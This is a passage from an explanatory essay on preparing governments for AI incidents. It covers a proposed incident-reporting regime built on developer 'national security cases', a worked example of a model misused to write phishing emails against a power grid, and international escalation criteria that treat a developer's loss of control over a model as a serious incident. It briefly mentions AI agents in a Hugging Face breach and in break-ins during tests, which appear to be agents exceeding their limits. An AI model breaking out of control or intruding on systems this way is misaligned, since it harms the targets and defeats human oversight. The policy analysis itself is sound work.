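Yudkowsky and Soares agree about the value of preparation, though they want a halt now. They note that some American officials wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before September 11, 2001, and used the attacks to justify doing so, although Iraq was largely unconnected to them. Advocates with a plan might similarly use a minor AI disaster to win a ban on superintelligence. But a policy that depends on a misunderstanding of the event may lose support once people understand it better.

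Security researchers generally treat an attack as the harm to prevent, and recommend hardening systems against it. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, advise governments to make critical infrastructure more resilient, add AI to cyber defenses responsibly and keep rehearsing attacks. Advocates of a halt to AI development can accept this advice. But those who expect AI to escape human control see an attack as a sign of a danger that securing hospitals and power stations would not stop.

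### What governments could prepare

Nobody had agreed beforehand on a threshold for a national crisis, so officials in the European exercises spent time debating whether they faced one. Two proposals are meant to settle such questions before an attack.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system that borrows from the rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. The developer would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency, which could coordinate the emergency response, investigate the cause and order every relevant developer to fix the problem.

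Ortega works through the example of an attack on an electricity grid. A developer that has claimed its safeguards will stop hackers from misusing a model discovers that someone has used the model to write deceptive emails to the grid's employees. The developer tells the agency within six hours. The agency warns the grid, checks that the attack has not yet happened and passes information about the attacker to the police. Twenty days after the report, the agency begins examining the developer's records and finds a new way around the safeguards. Developers then have to test their models against this method.

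This regime covers only publicly released models, so it would have had the same problem with the Hugging Face breach as a rule requiring evaluation only before release. Ortega suggests developers could write similar cases for internal use. Developers would also have a reason to claim as little as possible, because fewer claims would mean fewer incidents to report. The agency might therefore have to review each case before release.

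*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Three kinds of event would qualify without proof of harm: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a developer's loss of control over a model. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. The criteria also group incidents with a common cause, so several minor ones can count as a serious one.

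The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five warranted an international response, two warranted an alert, and three warranted neither. The five included the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude. The Hugging Face breach happened later, but it would probably have qualified as a loss of control, regardless of how little the agents took. The break-ins during tests run by Irregular might have counted as one group. By contrast, Gomez and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act and California's law usually require harm to have occurred.

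Better criteria will help only if someone applies them in time. AI developers usually see the first signs of an incident but have the least incentive to report them. An incident regime therefore also needs people inside each company who know what to report and have the authority to report it.

These plans would mainly help governments contain an incident and improve safeguards. A halt would need much more preparation. Barnett and Scher's agenda contains about 400 research questions, many about how to monitor chips, verify an agreement and respond to an emergency. The players in the RAND exercises also wanted a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI, which the two governments would have to set up while they still had time to build some trust.
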